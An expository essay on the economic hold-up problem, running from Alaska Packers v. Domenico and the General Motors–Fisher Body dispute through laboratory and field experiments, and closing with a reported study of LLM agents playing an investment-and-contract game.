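The case of the Alaskan fishing crew that Shavell mentions is *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1902. In March 1900 the men agreed in San Francisco to sail to Pyramid Harbor, Alaska, and work there for the salmon season. The company would pay each man $50 for the season plus two cents for every red salmon he helped catch. A later agreement raised the fixed sum to $60 for 21 of them. The company had invested about $150,000 in a Pyramid Harbor cannery, which was useless without fish.

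On May 19, with the season just opening, the men stopped work together. They demanded $100 each and said that otherwise they would go back to San Francisco. The company couldn't find replacements in time in such a remote place. After a few days its superintendent had a clerk copy out the contracts with the new figure, though he later testified that he had told the men he had no authority to change their terms. The men went back to work. When they returned to San Francisco, the company paid only the original amounts. The men sued, but they never received the $100.

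The trial judge sided with the men. He reasoned that the company could have sued them for breaking their contracts, but had chosen to give up that claim and make a new bargain that benefited both sides. The men got reasonable pay, and the company got to use its cannery.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision. Common law courts generally enforce a promise only if the other party gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The men had offered only the work they already owed. The company also had not freely given up its rights, since it knew nothing of the stoppage until the men came home. Quoting a Minnesota judgment, the court said that a party making such a demand "takes an unjustifiable advantage of the necessities of the other party".

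Courts disagreed about this at the time. The Ninth Circuit rejected *Goebel v. Linn*, a Michigan case in which an ice company had agreed to supply a brewery at $1.75 a ton and then refused to deliver for less than $3. The Michigan court made the brewery honour a promissory note for the higher price.

The trial judge was right that both sides were better off than if the men had sailed home. But enforcing such promises also encourages the next crew to stop work. The Ninth Circuit's rule has a weakness too, because a crew that knew it would have asked for cash before going back to work.

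### Was it really a hold-up?

At trial, the men said they had asked for more money because the company had given them rotten nets. They were paid partly by the fish, at two cents each, so $50 was the pay for 2,500 salmon. If bad nets were going to reduce each man's catch by that much, he was asking for compensation, not exploiting the season. The trial judge didn't believe them, because he thought it self-evident that the company wanted as many fish as possible and so had no reason to supply bad nets.

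Threedy (2001) argues in *A Fish Story* that this assumption decided the issue. The judge didn't consider that there might be too many fish for the cannery to handle, or that the company might be saving money on equipment. *A note about Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, in H2O's online collection of law casebooks, quotes Threedy's summary of several other possible explanations. In one, the nets were fine but unlike those used elsewhere, and the men, most of whom were new to Alaska and not fluent in English, honestly thought they wouldn't work. Threedy also suggests that changes in the labour market had made the men dissatisfied, and questions whether the company was at their mercy.

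These are possibilities, and the evidence at trial conflicted. The men also faced a deadline, since a crew that sailed home in May would have lost its season's earnings. The case is good evidence that a stoppage at the start of a short season can force a company to promise higher pay, but much weaker evidence that the men set out to exploit the company's investment.

Urgency can also favor the company. In the late 1940s, according to the Civil Rights and Labor History Consortium at the University of Washington, salmon packers on Puget Sound had the previous year's surplus in cold storage, and demand for fish was falling. They delayed the usual start of talks with the fishermen's union by six weeks. The approaching season now put more pressure on the fishermen.

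### What the law does about coerced changes

Sutton explains in *Duress by Threatened Breach of Contract* that courts traditionally used the consideration rule to control this kind of pressure. The rule is poorly suited to this because it can invalidate a fair change that both sides wanted, and a party can sometimes get round it by promising a small extra service.

The rule survives, but H2O's *Alaska Packers v. Domenico* notes that courts and the Uniform Commercial Code have added broad exceptions. Under the Code, which American states apply to sales of goods, parties acting in good faith can change a contract without fresh consideration. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, also accepts changes that are fair given circumstances nobody anticipated. It covers pressure separately, under the law of duress, which lets a party escape an agreement if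 an improper threat left it no reasonable alternative.

Urgency affects that last test because a company that could hire another crew next week has a reasonable alternative if the season lasts all year, but not if it lasts a month. The threat must also be improper, which is usually harder to show against an approver than against the fishermen, who had already promised to do the work. The rule in *Alaska Packers* doesn't apply to an approver who has made no such promise.

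## Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

Many textbooks repeated the story that Klein and colleagues told in 1978 about General Motors and Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies. In the usual account, Fisher Body exploited a contract that tied General Motors to it, and General Motors solved the problem by buying the company in 1926. Researchers who later checked the records found that important parts of this account were wrong. Klein has since revised it twice but has not persuaded his main critics.

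### The 1919 agreement

Six brothers ran Fisher Body, the largest maker of car bodies in the industry. Most cars were still open in 1919, but the Fishers had been making closed bodies since 1910 and supplied several carmakers, including Ford. General Motors worried about losing its supply. It tried to hire four of the brothers, who refused to split up, and then negotiated a partnership instead. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, sets out the main terms:

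- General Motors bought 60% of Fisher Body's shares for $27.6 million.
- Those shares went into a voting trust for five years. Its four trustees had to act unanimously, and one of them was Fred Fisher, the eldest brother, so General Motors couldn't use its majority to run the company.
- For ten years, General Motors would buy substantially all its car bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. Fisher Body could still supply other carmakers, but couldn't charge General Motors more than it charged them for similar bodies.

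Closed cars then rose from 17% of the industry's sales in 1920 to 43% in 1924 and 72% in 1926. General Motors more than doubled its output between 1924 and 1926. In June 1926 it acquired the 40% of Fisher Body that it didn't already own. According to Freeland's *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* (2000), it paid $136 million in its own stock for shares that the market valued at $92.3 million.

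### Could General Motors buy bodies elsewhere?

The supply contract allowed General Motors to get bodies from other sources under certain conditions before it was due to end in 1929, though the usual account treats General Motors as trapped until then. Brooks reproduces the wording. General Motors sent Fisher Body schedules of the bodies it needed. If Fisher Body was "unable through lack of facilities or for other reasons" to supply them, Article III gave General Motors "the right to place orders for such automobile bodies elsewhere". Under Article IV, if the shortfall was bad enough to "interfere materially with the general program of automobile production", General Motors could buy or build body plants. Article XI let it order elsewhere if Fisher Body's prices were substantially above the market average, after giving Fisher Body a chance to respond.

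The contract didn't specify where Fisher Body had to put new plants or who would pay for them. General Motors therefore needed Fisher Body's approval on both questions, after it had already committed itself to Fisher Body as a supplier. The exits helped General Motors less here because they dealt with missing or overpriced bodies. If Fisher Body delivered on time from a distant plant, General Motors had no clear right to buy elsewhere just because it wanted the plant next to its own.

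Klein has argued that General Motors could have escaped the contract before 1929 only by declaring bankruptcy. That is hard to reconcile with Articles III and IV, at least when bodies ran short, as they did in 1925. But the right to buy elsewhere may have been of little use, because the other firms that made closed bodies may not have had the capacity to supply General Motors, and new plants take time to build.

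Goldberg (2008), in *Lawyers asleep at the wheel?*, goes further and argues that the contract was never legally enforceable. Fisher Body could accept or reject the schedules it received, so it had arguably promised nothing. The contract would then have lacked consideration, the requirement that defeated the fishermen in *Alaska Packers*. Goldberg thinks General Motors's lawyers must have known this. Klein (2008), in *The enforceability of the GM–Fisher Body contract*, replies that both companies treated the contract as binding, and that this is what matters for explaining their behavior. His reply is good if the managers believed they were bound, but weaker if their lawyers had told them they could walk away.

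### Wasteful methods and distant plants

The 1978 article claimed that General Motors was unhappy with Fisher Body's prices and that Fisher Body refused to put its plants next to General Motors's assembly plants. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, explained how Fisher Body could have profited from this refusal. In Klein's reading, the 17.6% markup applied to variable costs such as wages and transport, and was meant to cover capital costs that Fisher Body couldn't bill separately.

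Suppose Fisher Body could do a job with either $100 of labour or a $60 machine. If it used labour, it would receive $117.60 and make $17.60. If it bought the machine, it would pay the $60 itself and receive nothing extra. Under the formula, Fisher Body would therefore make more money by using the more expensive method. Each extra dollar it spent on transporting bodies from a distant plant would likewise bring in $1.176.

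If Klein read the formula correctly, Fisher Body had an incentive to hold up General Motors, but there is little evidence that it did so. Klein relied on testimony that Alfred Sloan, General Motors's president at the time of the merger, gave in an antitrust case about 30 years later. Sloan said that Fisher Body had been unwilling to invest in plants next to General Motors's assembly plants. Coase reads this as a complaint about who should pay for the plants, not about where they should be built.

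The plants' addresses contradict the claim about location. Coase, with Brooks as his research assistant, found that Fisher Body had built nearly all its new body plants of the early 1920s close to General Motors factories. Klein himself later counted 12 of the 14 plants that Fisher Body added between 1919 and 1924 as near them. The contract required "the most modern, efficient and economical" methods, and Brooks found no evidence of deliberate waste. The trade press of the time praised Fisher Body's efficiency.

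Economists also disagreed about the investment that the contract was supposed to protect. The 1978 article emphasised metal-stamping machines and dies, which only General Motors could use. In *The Fable of Fisher Body* (2000), Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber objected that the bodies of this period were wooden frames with metal skins, so Fisher Body's investments were not specific to General Motors. Klein replied that even these bodies needed much more specialised equipment than open ones. But he later accepted that General Motors had bought and owned the dies and tools. In his revised view, the relationship-specific investment was Fisher Body's extra capacity, which it couldn't have switched to other customers quickly or cheaply.

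Klein has dropped the claims about plant location, wasteful methods and dies, but he still maintains that a hold-up took place.

### The Flint plant

Klein's second version, in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), dates the hold-up to 1925–26. He argues that the contract worked well until General Motors's demand for closed bodies surged. General Motors then wanted Fisher Body to build a large plant beside the Buick factory in Flint, Michigan. Fisher Body preferred to keep making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also supplied Chrysler. General Motors had to pay for the extra transport and handling, plus a 17.6% markup.

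Klein argues that Fisher Body used the four years left on the contract as leverage. In his account, it could keep supplying bodies from Detroit at General Motors's expense until General Motors offered it a large payment, which came through the merger. He has good evidence that the Flint plant was worth building. The day after it completed the purchase, General Motors announced an expansion program that included $5 million for body-making in Flint, and it later closed the Detroit plant. Fisher Body also had money to invest, since it was expanding its facilities for Chrysler at the time. Sloan testified that buying the rest of the company was "not a question of anything but a must".

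Freeland gives three reasons to doubt that Fisher Body was exploiting the contract. The first is that, according to a business history by Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury, the two companies replaced the cost-plus formula in 1924. Klein found that the documents Chandler and Salsbury cite dealt only with the brothers' employment. He also points to a letter of May 1926 in which Fisher Body's directors told shareholders that the 1919 contract had been "exceedingly profitable" and still had a short time to run. The directors didn't mention the formula, but Klein has the better evidence on this point.

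Freeland also notes that the voting trust expired in October 1924, after which General Motors could have used its 60% stake to overrule the brothers. Klein answers that General Motors could still nominate only half the board and two of the seven members of the committee that ran operations. It might also have faced a lawsuit from the minority shareholders if it had cancelled a contract that benefited them. Sloan testified that the company had to respect the owners of the other 40%.

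Freeland's third argument is that the brothers had little reason to harm General Motors because they had been receiving much of their pay in its stock since 1924. Klein calculates that they owned about 1.6% of General Motors through this plan and about 20% of Fisher Body. If General Motors overpaid Fisher Body by $1 million, the brothers' stake in Fisher Body would gain $200,000. General Motors would lose only $400,000 overall, because it owned 60% of Fisher Body. The brothers' share of that loss would be $6,400, so they would still have profited from the overpayment. But because General Motors lost only 40 cents for each dollar it overpaid, high prices alone were a weaker reason to buy the rest of Fisher Body than they might seem.

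Fisher Body's reason for refusing remains uncertain. Klein accepts that it had reason to be cautious. A plant in Flint would have been far from other carmakers, and when the contract ended in 1929, General Motors could have used the plant's location to demand lower prices. Fisher Body also had a large plant and other customers in Detroit. It could therefore have refused because it feared being held up, or because it was holding up General Motors.

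Klein answers that Fisher Body could have asked for a longer contract, and that General Motors could have financed the plant, as it had financed others. He infers from the deadlock that Fisher Body wanted more than protection. Coase considered the deadlock an ordinary business disagreement, and thought it absurd that General Motors would have promoted the Fisher brothers if they were exploiting it. Klein replies that most of the brothers' senior appointments came before the dispute. However, General Motors put Lawrence Fisher in charge of Cadillac in 1925, the year the dispute began.

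### Who paid for the Chevrolet plants?

In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, Klein (2007) moved the date of the hold-up back to 1922. General Motors had asked for new body plants beside its Chevrolet assembly plants, and by 1924 there were six. Fisher Body financed three, while General Motors financed the other three and leased them to Fisher Body. Klein argues that Fisher Body should have paid for all six under the original understanding, because the 17.6% markup was meant to give it a return on its plants.

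Suppose Fisher Body's variable costs are 100 a year and it needs plants costing 100. It earns 17.6 a year from the markup, or 17.6% of what it has invested, before overheads. If General Motors pays for half of the plants and the formula stays the same, Fisher Body earns the same 17.6 on an investment of 50, and its return doubles to 35.2%. But if Fisher Body paid a full commercial rent for the plants it leased, much of the gain would go back to General Motors.

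This version is compatible with the finding that Fisher Body put its plants in the right places. In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein argues that Fisher Body threatened not to build beside the assembly plants, then agreed to build there in exchange for better terms. If the threat worked, we would expect the plants to be well placed, just as an approver that can stall may get paid without causing any delay. But this makes the claim harder to test, since a well-placed plant could result from either a hold-up or ordinary cooperation.

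The new version also conflicts with Klein's earlier ones. In 2000 he described 1919–24 as the years when the contract worked properly, and he counted plants financed by General Motors among the evidence. He has also changed his view of the merger. In 1988 he wrote that its terms were highly favourable to Fisher Body, and in 2000 he treated the merger as the payment that ended the hold-up. Later he argued that General Motors had negotiated a price that gave Fisher Body no continuing return from the hold-up. The price General Motors paid can't easily support both views, though the revised account could still be correct.

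Brooks objects that the contract didn't require Fisher Body to pay for such plants. Klein himself says nobody in 1919 foresaw the request, so it is unclear where the obligation came from. Small plants beside Chevrolet factories would also have made Fisher Body less able to serve other carmakers, and it could reasonably ask for something in return. When Coase visited American companies in 1931–32, he found that customers normally paid for equipment that only they would use.

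The surviving records suggest a mundane reason for the arrangement. At a meeting in July 1922, Fred Fisher proposed building the plants on Chevrolet's land and leasing them to his company. According to the minutes, those present agreed that Fisher Body shouldn't issue more senior securities, meaning those with a prior claim on its money, so General Motors should own the plants. Brooks warns against reading too much into this, because disputes tend to sound calmer in minutes than they were. Coase thought it "highly unlikely" that Fisher Body had held up Chevrolet, though he said he couldn't be certain.

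### The brothers' ultimatum of 1934

Freeland argues that the clearest hold-up came after the merger. The Fisher brothers lost their fortune in the Depression and had to sell 500,000 General Motors shares at $24 each to pay their debts. In 1933 they asked for the right to buy 200,000 shares at $40, then the market price, expecting the price to rise. The company refused but gave them a larger share in its bonus plan. In March 1934 they threatened to leave together.

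Sloan agreed to options on 100,000 shares. Lawyers then advised that neither General Motors nor its largest shareholder, the chemical company Du Pont, could legally grant them, so senior executives of the two companies provided the options from their own holdings. William du Pont wrote that most of the executives at the meeting felt the demand was "almost a 'hold up'".

General Motors had acquired Fisher Body's factories but not the brothers' knowledge. According to du Pont's letter, the Fishers had deliberately kept the body business separate, so that other managers knew little about it. Most large independent makers of closed bodies had also disappeared since the merger. Sloan had allowed the separation because he wanted the brothers' goodwill, and even in 1934 he resisted making the options conditional on a promise to stay. General Motors responded by spreading the options over three years,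 retiring the two eldest brothers and taking over the management of the body division.

Klein doubts that this was a hold-up. No contract required the brothers to stay, and they no longer had the stock that had been their main incentive. Companies often give managers new options after a market crash to restore their motivation. He estimates that the options were worth about $1 million, compared with the roughly $65 million the brothers received in 1926. He also argues that if using a gap in the contract counts as hold-up in 1934, it should count in 1925 too.

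That last point is fair, but the evidence is more direct for 1934 than for 1925. A letter from the time describes an explicit threat in 1934 and General Motors' reaction to it, whereas Klein has to infer what Fisher Body was demanding in 1925. Even so, the letter gives only the executives' side and doesn't show how much a rival would have paid the brothers to move.

### Are contracts and reputation usually enough?

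Coase's scepticism dated from his visit in 1931–32. He had worked out for himself that a supplier with specialised equipment would be at its customer's mercy, and he thought this might explain why firms merge. Businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the problem. For instance, a customer could buy the specialised equipment and leave it in the supplier's factory, as General Motors did with Fisher Body's dies.

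Coase also visited A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee. General Motors was its main customer, and much of its equipment was useful only for General Motors cars. Yet the two companies stayed independent and worked together well for decades. Coase concluded that contracts, along with each side's wish to keep doing business with the other, are usually enough to prevent hold-up.

Klein accepts this only within what he calls the self-enforcing range. If a supplier could gain 10 by exploiting a gap in the contract but would then lose future business worth 30, it has no reason to exploit the gap. If a change in the market raises the possible gain to 40, reputation no longer protects the customer. A rigid contract can then leave the customer worse off. General Motors had promised to buy only from Fisher Body so that Fisher Body could safely invest, and in Klein's view that promise later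 left General Motors exposed to hold-up.

But the rise in demand also made General Motors a more valuable customer to keep. If the value of future business grew from 30 to 90 while the possible gain from holding up General Motors grew from 10 to 40, Fisher Body would still have had good reason not to do so. Klein acknowledges this difficulty and suggests, though he isn't certain, that closed bodies had become so important that Fisher Body could threaten all of General Motors's business.

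Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, offers another explanation, which doesn't depend on reputation. The paper extends Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory of ownership by letting the parties also sign a contract to trade a fixed quantity. In its model, either company can pay for improvements to the body plants, and both benefit from them. The companies do best by giving one side the strongest possible reason to invest.

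Suppose an improvement to the plants lowers Fisher Body's costs by 4 and is worth 2 to General Motors when the companies trade. It also makes the plants more useful to whichever company controls them, by 1 for Fisher Body or 2 for General Motors. Roider adds up each company's gains, which come to 5 for Fisher Body and 4 for General Motors. Fisher Body should therefore own the plants and invest in them, and an exclusive contract helps by strengthening its position in later bargaining. Now suppose the boom in closed cars raises General Motors's gain from trade to 4 and its gain from control to 5. Its total becomes 9, so General Motors should own the plants and pay for them.

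Roider's model explains why two experienced companies might sensibly sign the 1919 contract and then abandon it in 1926. It also supports Klein's view that rising demand led to the merger. But in Roider's account, Fisher Body was the company at risk from later bargaining. General Motors would have captured more of the return on any new plant that Fisher Body paid for, so Fisher Body had less reason to build one. The model can't show whether the refusal to build in Flint was a bargaining tactic, because Roider takes the refusal as a fact to be explained.

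### How could records tell hold-up from hard bargaining?

The two sides agree on most of what happened in 1925. They disagree about whether it was a hold-up, because a company that asks for more money when its partner wants something new may be covering its costs or exploiting its partner's position.

Suppose the Flint plant would have been worth 20 to General Motors and would have cost Fisher Body 8, including lost business in Detroit. A price of 8 would have compensated Fisher Body, and an equal split of the remaining 12 would have raised the price to 14. That price included a hold-up only if General Motors could have got a better one before it committed itself to Fisher Body. If a rival would have agreed to build such a plant for 9, the extra 5 came from the commitment. If no rival could have built it, General Motors would have faced the same price of 14 in 1919, and the price reflected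 Fisher Body's bargaining strength.

Letters and accounts from the time could help to separate these possibilities:

| Record | What would suggest hold-up | What would suggest an ordinary dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher Body's estimate of its own costs and risks in Flint | It demanded much more than they came to | It asked for about that amount |
| Offers made during the talks | It turned down a longer contract and full financing | It asked for these and General Motors refused |
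| Prices and capacity of other body makers | General Motors had good alternatives in 1919 but none in 1925 | Its alternatives were much the same in both years |
| Terms that uncommitted customers got for similar plants | General Motors got worse terms | General Motors got similar terms |

No single row would be decisive, because a high demand, for example, might reflect an honest but mistaken estimate of the risks. The rent on the Chevrolet plants would be especially useful for judging the 1922 version, because it would show how much General Motors gave up by financing them. Brooks remarks that there is plenty of speculation about that episode but few useful facts.

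Testimony from the people involved is weak evidence of a hold-up. Sloan testified about 30 years after the events, in a case about Du Pont's stake in General Motors. He said the contract had become "burdensome", but a change in the market can make a contract burdensome without anyone exploiting it.

### Why one case can't settle the wider argument

Even complete records of the case wouldn't show how common hold-up is. Coase thought that hold-up rarely led to a merger but never denied that it could, and Klein accepts that hold-up is the exception. Both views could be true whether or not Fisher Body held up General Motors. Klein and colleagues also chose the case to illustrate their theory, so it isn't a representative sample.

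Counting known hold-ups wouldn't give a reliable answer either. Klein points out that people who expect to be exploited don't make the investment. Hold-ups could therefore be rare because the danger is small or because people take costly steps to avoid it.

The merger also does not prove that a hold-up caused it. Freeland lists several other motives. General Motors wanted to keep the Fisher brothers, design bodies and chassis together, and stop rivals from using Fisher Body's capacity. It also feared that the remaining shares might end up with unfriendly owners. Any of these motives might have been enough without a hold-up, and General Motors' managers had discussed a merger as early as 1922, well before the dispute over Flint.

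Studies of many firms are more informative about mergers than a single case. Klein cites a large body of research that finds firms are more likely to make an input themselves when it requires relationship-specific investment. This supports part of the theory, whatever happened at Fisher Body. But the finding doesn't show that anyone had been held up, since firms may merge because they fear a hold-up or because specialised work is easier to coordinate under one owner.

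## Which contracts protect an investment, and do people and AI agents act as theory predicts?

The surviving records of the Fisher Body dispute can't show what the two companies would have done under a different contract, but experimenters can compare contracts by giving people the same investment decision under each one. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) ran this comparison with 960 participants in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on large language models play the same game.

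### One product and four contracts

A seller has a product that is worth 10 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. Before they trade, the seller can spend 8 adapting it to the buyer's needs, which makes it worth 22 to the buyer. This investment is worthwhile because it adds 12 in value. As in Grossman and Hart's model, the buyer can see the investment but no court could verify it. Both sides first decide whether to take part, and each earns 0 if either declines.

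Economists predict the outcome by backward induction. They work out the best last move for a player who cares only about money, then the best move before that, and so on back to the start.

With no contract, the buyer names a price after seeing the product, and the seller can only accept or reject it. The seller has no other customer and would accept almost anything, so the buyer offers about 0 for either version. Adapting would cost the seller 8 and bring in nothing, so it doesn't adapt.

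With a fixed price of 15, the sale goes through automatically. The seller gets 15 whether or not it invests, so it doesn't spend the 8. The buyer would then pay 15 for something worth 10, so it refuses to sign.

An option contract gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at 15. Suppose first that the option is binding, so no other sale can take place if the buyer doesn't use it. The buyer will pay 15 for the adapted product but not for the unadapted one. The seller earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise, so it adapts.

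Now suppose the option is renegotiable, meaning the buyer can let it lapse and make its own offer. The buyer then offers about 0 for either version, as it would with no contract, and the seller doesn't adapt.

| Contract | Profits if the seller adapts | Profits if it doesn't | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seller −8, buyer 22 | Seller 0, buyer 10 | No adaptation |
| Fixed price | Seller 7, buyer 7 | Seller 15, buyer −5 | Buyer won't sign |
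| Binding option | Seller 7, buyer 7 | Seller 0, buyer 0 | Adaptation |
| Renegotiable option | Seller −8, buyer 22 | Seller 0, buyer 10 | No adaptation |

Even a binding option makes the sale depend on the adaptation only if its price is between 10 and 22. At a price of 9, the buyer would buy either version, so the seller would have no reason to adapt. At 23, the buyer would buy neither version.

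The binding option also works only because it blocks deals that both sides would later want. If the buyer lets the option lapse on an adapted product, selling it at a price of 1 would leave both better off than no sale. An experimenter can forbid that sale, but in business two parties can usually change their contract if both agree.

### Who benefits from the investment?

Yao and colleagues explain that whether a contract can protect an investment when the parties are free to renegotiate depends on who benefits directly from the investment. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) and *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) show that options and ordinary legal remedies can work when the investor benefits, for example when a seller's investment cuts its own costs. But when the other party benefits, a renegotiable contract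 may do no better than no contract, according to Che and Hausch's *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999).

Suppose a product costs the seller 12 to make, and investing 8 would cut that cost to 2. The buyer has agreed to pay 15, and a court will enforce the sale. The seller earns 3 without the investment and 5 with it, so it invests. If the buyer later asks for a lower price, the seller can insist on 15. In Hoppe and Schmitz's game, by contrast, the seller has no reason to adapt under an enforceable price, because the benefit goes to the buyer.

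Buyers and sellers often agree on a quantity before they know how much the buyer will need. Suppose the buyer is equally likely to need 60 or 140 units, and a machine would save the seller 1 per unit. The machine would save 100 on average, so the seller should buy it if it costs less than that. With no contract and an equal split of the saving, the seller would expect to keep only 50.

Now suppose they sign a contract for 100 units, which a court will order both sides to carry out if either insists. If the buyer needs 140, the seller keeps the whole saving on 100 units but shares the saving on the other 40, so it gains 120 from a machine that saves 140. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 20 a holdup tax. If the buyer needs only 60, it has to pay the seller to cancel the other 40. The seller can ask for more because the machine would have made those units more profitable. The seller gains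 80 from a machine that saves only 60, and Edlin and Reichelstein call the extra 20 a breach subsidy. The tax and the subsidy cancel out, so the seller expects to gain exactly 100.

Lawyers call such a court order specific performance. Courts more often award expectation damages, which let a party break the contract if it pays the other side what that side would have earned from the deal. Edlin and Reichelstein find that if only one side invests, either remedy can give it the right incentive. If both sides invest, damages generally fail, because the party that breaks the contract gets no subsidy to offset the tax. Specific performance can still work, but only under extra assumptions about costs and bargaining.

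A contract can protect the 60/100/10 project because the investment benefits the investor. Suppose that, before building starts, the approver gives the investor an option to obtain consent for 20. Even if the approver later asks for 45, the investor can pay 20. This works only if the approver may lawfully sell its consent, a court will enforce the deal, and the investor holds the option. In the experiment, the option belongs to the buyer, who can exploit the investment.

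### What people did

Hoppe and Schmitz's participants played the game once, for money. Yao and colleagues give the results from the manuscript of the study:

| Contract | Predicted investment | Pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22 of 53 (41.5%) |
| Fixed price | None | 15 of 64 (23.4%) |
| Renegotiable option | None | 43 of 64 (67.2%) |
| Binding option | All | 50 of 55 (90.9%) |

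The theory's predictions were close to the results only for the binding option. Under the fixed price, 46 of the 64 pairs signed a contract that the buyer should have refused. In about a third of those pairs, the seller then spent 8 on the adaptation even though the price was already settled.

*Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation* (Yang, 2021) reviews 26 studies published between 1993 and 2020. All of them found that people invested too little, but the shortfall was smaller than theory predicts. Yang attributes the smaller shortfall largely to people's concern for how others fare. In theory, hold-up disappears if the party that doesn't invest has an outside option good enough to set the price, because the investor then keeps all further gains. Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004) tested this in *Specific Investments, Holdup, and the Outside Option Principle* and found that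 investment was still below the efficient level.

Concern for others could explain why 41.5% of sellers invested without a contract, but not easily why the renegotiable option raised this share to 67.2%, since the buyer was equally free to set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract changed what people felt entitled to. The idea comes from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), in which each side judges the outcome against the contract it signed. A seller who has adapted the product and seen the figure 15 in the contract may angrily reject an offer of 3, even though this costs it 3. A buyer who expects that reaction will offer more, which makes adapting safer.

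Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory in *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (2011). Buyers chose between a rigid contract with a single price and a flexible contract with a range of prices, before anyone knew whether the seller's costs would be high or low. Sellers then competed for the contract in an auction. If a flexible contract allows any price from 40 to 100, a seller who receives 50 may feel cheated and do worse work, which the theory calls shading. A seller who won the auction at a fixed price of 45 has less reason to complain, but won't trade if its costs turn out to be 60. The experiment found that flexible contracts let the parties adjust to changed costs but led to significantly more shading.

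Erlei and Reinhold ran their own version of the experiment and found a substantially different pattern of shading. The results also depended on whether buyers chose the type of contract, so sellers were probably reacting partly to that choice and not only to the terms. Hoppe and Schmitz write only that reference points "might" explain their result.

### Promises and threats

People can also reduce hold-up by talking. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had a seller invest, and then both sides named the share they wanted. Without communication, sellers invested little and the two sides often made incompatible demands. Letting one side send a message helped but didn't fully solve the problem, and the pairs that agreed mostly chose a fair division. Surprisingly, sellers did at least as well when the buyer sent the message as when they sent it themselves.

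A buyer can promise to pay a fair price, and a seller who has invested can threaten to reject an unfair one. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) found in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* that both reduced hold-up. Investors relied on their own threats as much as on their partners' promises, but the promises were more credible.

Their explanation is that most people want both to be fair and to keep their word. Both motives lead a fair-minded buyer who has promised a fair price to pay it, but they conflict for a seller who has threatened to walk away. Suppose the investor in the 60/100/10 project has made such a threat, and the approver still demands 40 for its consent. If the investor pays, it ends up with 0 and the approver with 40. If it refuses, it loses 50 and the approver gets nothing. Refusing makes the outcome even less equal, so a fair-minded investor is less likely to carry out the threat.

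### Pen wholesalers in Chennai

Iyer and Schoar looked for hold-up in a real market, the wholesale pen trade in Chennai, India. They first described their experiment in *The Importance of Holdup in Contracting* (2008) and published a revised account, *Contracting when enforcement is weak*, in 2024. They hired 46 entrepreneurs to pose as shoppers. The entrepreneurs made 494 visits to 107 wholesalers and ordered 500 to 750 pens each time. A typical order was about 5% of a wholesaler's weekly revenue.

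Iyer and Schoar randomly chose whether each order would be for plain pens or pens printed with a logo. A wholesaler could easily resell plain pens, but printed ones were worth almost nothing to anyone else. Going to court over such an order wasn't practical, so a wholesaler who had printed the pens depended on the shopper to come back and pay.

According to the revised account, wholesalers protected themselves by asking for part of the money in advance. After bargaining, they took 36% of the price upfront for printed pens and 12% for plain ones. They didn't charge extra for the risk, since the price of printed pens was only about 0.4 rupees higher, which was the cost of printing. The advance covered only about 40% of what the printed pens cost the wholesaler, so shoppers could still demand a large discount later.

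Iyer and Schoar argue that the advance was mainly a way to screen customers, because someone who doubts they will return won't want to pay it. Wholesalers could then break even as long as few of the shoppers who paid it disappeared. They put the limit at under 10%, though the formula and prices they give imply about 16%. Either figure suggests that wholesalers expected most shoppers to honour the deal. In a survey three months later, only 5% of wholesalers said they worried about renegotiation, and only 9% had ever experienced it. Their main fear was that a shopper would never come back.

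Iyer and Schoar arranged 75 more orders to see what would happen if shoppers did try to renegotiate. On the day of delivery, the shopper phoned to say the client had cancelled, and asked for 30% off, then 20%, 10% and finally 5%. An hour later, the shopper called again to say the order was back on at the original price.

Of the 35 wholesalers with printed pens, 21 agreed to a discount, compared with 13 of the 40 with plain pens. Counting refusals as zero, the average discount was 4% for printed pens and 1% for plain ones. On printed pens, larger advances went with smaller discounts. As the theory predicts, wholesalers with specialised goods were in a weaker position, but they gave up much less than the shoppers asked for. Fourteen refused any discount on printed pens, even though they couldn't sell them elsewhere, and eight of the 14 hung up. The wholesalers who refused may have wanted a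 reputation for not giving in.

Wholesalers also passed up chances to exploit the shoppers. Of the 25 who had taken an advance on plain pens and refused a discount, 15 agreed to return the money, even though the shopper was breaking the deal. None of the 14 who refused a discount on printed pens agreed to return the money.

It is less clear that the wholesalers saw the phone call as a hold-up. Iyer and Schoar wrote in 2008 that the wholesalers clearly did, because some asked to speak to the client or see proof of the cancellation. The 2024 version treats the same requests as a sign that the wholesalers weren't sure. They may therefore have given some of the discounts out of sympathy for a customer in trouble.

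Iyer and Schoar (2015), in *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, conclude that people in business are generally reluctant to hold each other up. But they also avoid renegotiations that would help both sides, for fear of seeming to take advantage.

### AI agents in the same game

The AI agents showed almost no such reluctance. Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play both roles. Each agent represented a company, was told to maximise its profit, and received the full rules. The researchers wrote 96 business scenarios, such as adapting a seawater treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks. The amounts were in thousands of dollars, and the researchers tripled them in half of the scenarios.

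Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 576 games with no contract or with the renegotiable option. Every buyer refused to sign under the fixed price. In another 288 games with no contract, Yao and colleagues added a sentence to the rules that gave 15 as a commonly quoted but non-binding price. No seller adapted in those games either.

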